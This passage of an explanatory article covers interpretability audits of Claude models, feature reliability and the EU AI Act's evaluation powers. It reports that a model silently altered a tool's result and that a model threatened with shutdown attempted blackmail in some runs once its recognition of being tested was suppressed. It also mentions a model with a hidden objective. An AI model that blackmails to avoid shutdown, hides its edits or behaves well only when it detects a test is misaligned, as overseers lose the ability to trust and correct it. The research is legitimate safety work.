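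These words can be misread. In a test of Opus 4.5, "fake" and "fraud" appeared when the model read search results that the testers had invented, so they reflected a correct suspicion that someone else was being deceptive. In a third case from the Opus 4.6 audit, the model replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one and didn't say so. The lens showed "hiding", but before the tool had returned anything, and Gurnee and colleagues think the word reflected an instruction that tool calls were private. An auditor who saw only the list of words could have taken "hiding" as evidence of deception by the model.

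The most informative result came from a fictional scenario in which an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers removed the internal directions for 28 such words and word fragments and ran the scenario again.

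| | Unchanged model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning says that it is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The perfect score therefore depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested. That recognition works like a shortcut, because it leads to good behaviour in the test but may be absent when the model is in use. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on the ground that blackmail is wrong. The removed directions also included those for "fake" and "sham", which may help the model judge dishonesty, so removing them could have caused some of the 13 attempts by damaging its other reasoning.

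Gurnee and colleagues present the Opus 4.6 readings as case studies and do not connect them to a decision about the model's release. Their work led to a new kind of training, which they tried on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles relevant to the task. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. When the researchers removed the internal directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model had no effect, so the improvement depended almost entirely on what the training had added.

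### Who can check the readings

Anthropic developed the lens, chose the cases and holds the Claude models' weights, which are not public. It invited comments on the work from outside researchers, including Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models. According to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

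These replications support the method, but they can't confirm what happened inside Opus 4.6 when it edited the scores. To check that, an outsider would need the model's weights or someone at Anthropic to run the test. Outsiders are in a similar position to a refused loan applicant, who has to rely on the lender's account of its own model. Anthropic has a reason to look for faults before they cause harm, and publishing signs of deception in its own products is some evidence that it did. But a reader of the paper can't tell how the published cases compare with the rest of the audit.

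The lens also misses some of what a model does. It can only produce single tokens, so an idea without a one-token name may not appear. Some of its lists make no sense to people. According to Anthropic, the activity that the lens reads plays little part in speaking fluently or recalling simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad habit might also become automatic and involve little of this activity. They do not claim that monitoring it would be enough.

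They also applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when the prompt was a simple multiplication, but never in a comparison model without the objective. However, the researchers already knew which two words to count. An auditor who did not suspect the objective would have seen them among others such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and would have had to realise that they mattered.

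### Features that fail on unfamiliar text

An auditor who examines a model's internal features on some texts can draw conclusions about other texts only if each feature keeps its meaning, but features from sparse autoencoders often don't. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that researchers had linked to a model's refusal of harmful requests. They had found it by training an autoencoder on conversations, and it did not carry over to ordinary web pages. Other researchers tried using autoencoders to detect spurious correlations, which showed promise when data were scarce or corrupted and the correlation was simple, but often failed on data unlike those used in training.

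One difficulty is that the features depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Changing a feature can also have different effects on similar inputs, or affect several behaviours at once. If suppressing a feature labelled "refusal" also makes a model less polite and worse at arithmetic, the label describes at most part of what the feature does.

Lee and colleagues give an example of a feature with two possible meanings that can't be distinguished using familiar text. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and writes "el doctor", the masculine form. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for "doctor" and leads to the masculine form could then mean "this person is a doctor" or "this person is male". In the first case, the model is inferring sex from profession, which is a bias, while in the second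 the neuron is only applying Spanish grammar. To find out which, an auditor would have to try sentences about women who are doctors and men who are not. The stars and moons example had the same problem, but here it affects the explanation as well as the model.

### Interpretation as evaluation

Lee and colleagues nevertheless argue that interpretation should count as a form of evaluation, alongside scores on tests. They make this conditional on three standards. A claim about a model's inner workings must be falsifiable, so that some experiment could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and under small changes. And it must predict how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. They judge four common types of method as follows:

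| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Models built around concepts that experts have named | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Maps of which words the network attends to | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the methods meets all three standards. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and a method might do better in one study than in another. For instance, the blackmail experiment was falsifiable because removing the test-related directions might have changed nothing. It also suggests a prediction that someone without access to the weights could check. If recognising the test helps to prevent blackmail, the unaltered model should attempt blackmail more often in scenarios that look more realistic.

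An explanation's ability to predict a model's behavior matters most when there are too many inputs to test. If it correctly predicts failures on new kinds of text, an auditor has some reason to rely on it elsewhere. Correct predictions don't settle whether the model's criteria are reasonable, though. For example, experiments could establish that "I'm a nurse" makes a model more willing to discuss overdoses, but people would still have to decide whether the statement should have that effect.

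### What the European Commission can demand

An outside auditor with legal powers could depend less on developers. The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, that are separate from its rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has requested are not sufficient. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

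For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model through an application programming interface (API) or other appropriate technical means, including source code. An API lets an evaluator send inputs and receive outputs, which is roughly the access the unsuccessful team had in the hidden-objective exercise. The phrase "other appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover a model's weights and internal activity, but the article doesn't mention either. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

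Besides access to the weights, the experts would need the computing power to run the model, and they would have to train their own autoencoders or calculate their own lens. If they borrowed the developer's tools to save time, they would have to check those tools too.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 so far.
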